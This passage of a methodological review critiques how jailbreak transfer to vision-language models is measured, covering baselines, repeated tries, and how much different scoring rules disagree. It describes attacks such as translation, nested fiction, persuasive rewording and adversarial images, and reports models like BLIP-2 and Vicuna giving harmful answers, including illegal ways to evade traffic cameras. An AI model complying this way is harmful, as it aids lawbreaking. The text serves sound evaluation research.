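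The formula also explains much of the gap between Niu's average and combined figures. Two independent tries at the average rates would succeed at least once on 66% of requests to mPLUG-Owl2 (59% reported), 51% to MiniGPT-v2 (59%), 34% to InstructBLIP (33%) and 38% to LLaVA (28%). The reported combined rate is higher only for MiniGPT-v2. FORCE's rates for up to 100 images per request call for the same caution because they come without a matching baseline.

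A one-try success rate is not enough to predict the rate over many tries, because a model may be more likely to answer some requests than others. If a model has a 1% chance of answering each of 100 requests, it will answer about 63 of them at least once in 100 tries each. If it always answers one request and never answers the other 99, its one-try rate is also 1%, but more tries add nothing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that as they raised a language model's randomness setting, the average one-try rate stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, while the chances of success on individual requests became much more varied.

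A fair test can allow a jailbreak image many tries, since a real attacker can keep trying, but it must give the ordinary image just as many. Comparing many tries with a single try is the sort of error that Chouldechova and colleagues liken to a medical study that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The new treatment could look better even if it did nothing.

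Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless answers per request will produce at least one false success for about 63% of requests. A judge accurate enough for single answers may therefore be far too unreliable for picking the best of 100.

### How far scoring rules disagree

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the scoring rule matters. They ran eight text attacks on three language models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, with the same 50 requests, and scored the results in three ways:

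- The first rule counts any answer that contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- The second uses a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers.
- The third asks a larger language model whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

The third rule, adapted from a scoring method called StrongREJECT, is the closest to Schaeffer and colleagues' requirement that an answer be both harmful and useful. With r equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and with specificity s and convincingness c each rated from 1 to 5, the score is

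(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

An answer counts as a success if its score is above 0.5. The table gives the combined results for the three models.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
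| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks under the first two rules and the worst under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

No rule was always the strictest. The classifier rejected every answer to the fictional-story attack, while the model judge accepted more than a third. Without human judgements of the individual answers, nobody can say which was right. When an attack produced several answers, the rules also differed in how they selected among them, so the gaps reflect the whole procedure and not just the judge. Still, a 93-point gap is larger than nearly any transfer effect researchers have debated.

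These were text attacks, but the same error can occur with optimised images. An image that confuses a second VLM may make it ramble or repeat the request, which would count as transfer under the first rule but not the third. A strict rule can err in the other direction, because an image that weakens a model's refusals without producing a specific answer would score zero. Reporting refusals and useful harmful answers separately would show both effects.

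The models also differ widely in the no-attack row. Under the model judge, all of the successes came from Vicuna, which complied with 24% of the unaltered requests. Zong and colleagues found much lower rates for Vicuna on other collections of requests. This variation matters for transfer because Vicuna is the language backbone of LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and many other VLMs in these studies. If a baseline comes from another study that used different requests, its error can easily be larger than the effect of the image.

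### JaiLIP and success on the attacked model

An attack's success rate can be accurate without measuring transfer. In June 2026, Florida International University publicised an attack called JaiLIP on its news site. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, compares an altered picture of a panda to a "skeleton key" for a business's AI agent. He reports that such images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses, and mentions tests on BLIP-2. A reader could easily conclude that one picture works on many systems.

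*JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025) does not test transfer. Mia and Amini made one set of images on BLIP-2 and tested it on BLIP-2, then did the same with MiniGPT-4. The only comparison across models is therefore between two separate attacks.

The evidence that the attack works on the attacked models is fairly good. Mia and Amini used the unaltered picture as a control, which Niu and colleagues did not. They had each model continue passages of text and used an automatic service to detect abusive language. The service flagged 33.7% of BLIP-2's continuations with the clean picture and 69.2% with the altered one. For MiniGPT-4, the figures were 28.0% and 66.4%. On 150 questions about transport, with GPT-5 as the judge, BLIP-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 30.0% to 75.3%. The standard error of that increase is about 5 points, so chance cannot explain it.

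Mia and Amini print a sample in which BLIP-2 was asked for a way to roll through stop signs without being caught by traffic cameras. Given the clean picture, BLIP-2 only repeated the request. Given the altered one, it offered some illegal suggestions but also told the driver to come to a complete stop, which the request was meant to avoid. A rule based on refusal phrases would count both answers as jailbreaks, as would Niu and colleagues' third type of success, even though the first answer came without an attack.

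The danger to businesses depends on which model they use. An image made on the public version of BLIP-2 should work on a company's unmodified copy, but JaiLIP's results give no estimate of the risk to a company that uses an unrelated model. Bailey and colleagues' images never transferred between BLIP-2 and LLaVA, though they were made for a different goal. Zimmerman directs part of the warning at "open-source or lightly protected systems", where it is most justified.

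Mia and Amini also describe Niu's attack as transferring strongly to MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, although they wrote more than a year after Schaeffer and colleagues had criticised that claim. They mention neither the missing baselines nor the fact that InstructBLIP gave a direct harmful answer to only 6% of the requests.

### What a convincing claim must report

A claim of transfer has to start with the target model's success rate without an attack, on the same requests and with the same randomness settings. For a VLM, the researchers should measure this with text alone and again with an ordinary picture, because adding any picture can weaken a model's refusals. The effect of the jailbreak image is then

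transfer effect = success with the jailbreak image − success with the ordinary image

Schaeffer and colleagues came close to this by comparing each finished image with the image the search started from. If an attack also changes the text, the ordinary picture should be tested with the same added text. This matters because in UltraBreak's tests without the image, the text alone accounted for nearly all of the success on one target.

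Researchers also need to report how many requests they used, how many images and answers they tried for each, and how they chose among the answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of answers allowed can reverse a ranking of attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the fictional-story attack by 32 points when it was allowed up to 25 answers and the story attack only one. The rewriting attack lost by 50 points when it ran one search instead of five and both attacks were allowed up to five answers.

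Researchers should test transfer on models unrelated to the source models, or state what the models share. Niu's targets were not all independent of the source models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' list of components, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both have versions that use Vicuna and the same type of vision encoder, while MiniGPT-v2 uses Llama 2, as one of the source versions did. Testing on related models is useful, but success there does not show that an image would work on a model built from other components.

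Finally, the researchers should publish the scoring rule and check it against people's judgements on a sample of answers, including answers to the ordinary picture. Saving all the answers would let others rescore them under a different rule. Independent comparisons also help because they test attacks from different groups on the same questions. *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, the 2024 check of earlier attacks, did this with 1,445 harmful questions and 11 language models and VLMs. With that many questions in each condition, the standard error in the earlier example would fall from 6 points to under 2, and a 5-point rise would be worth taking seriously.
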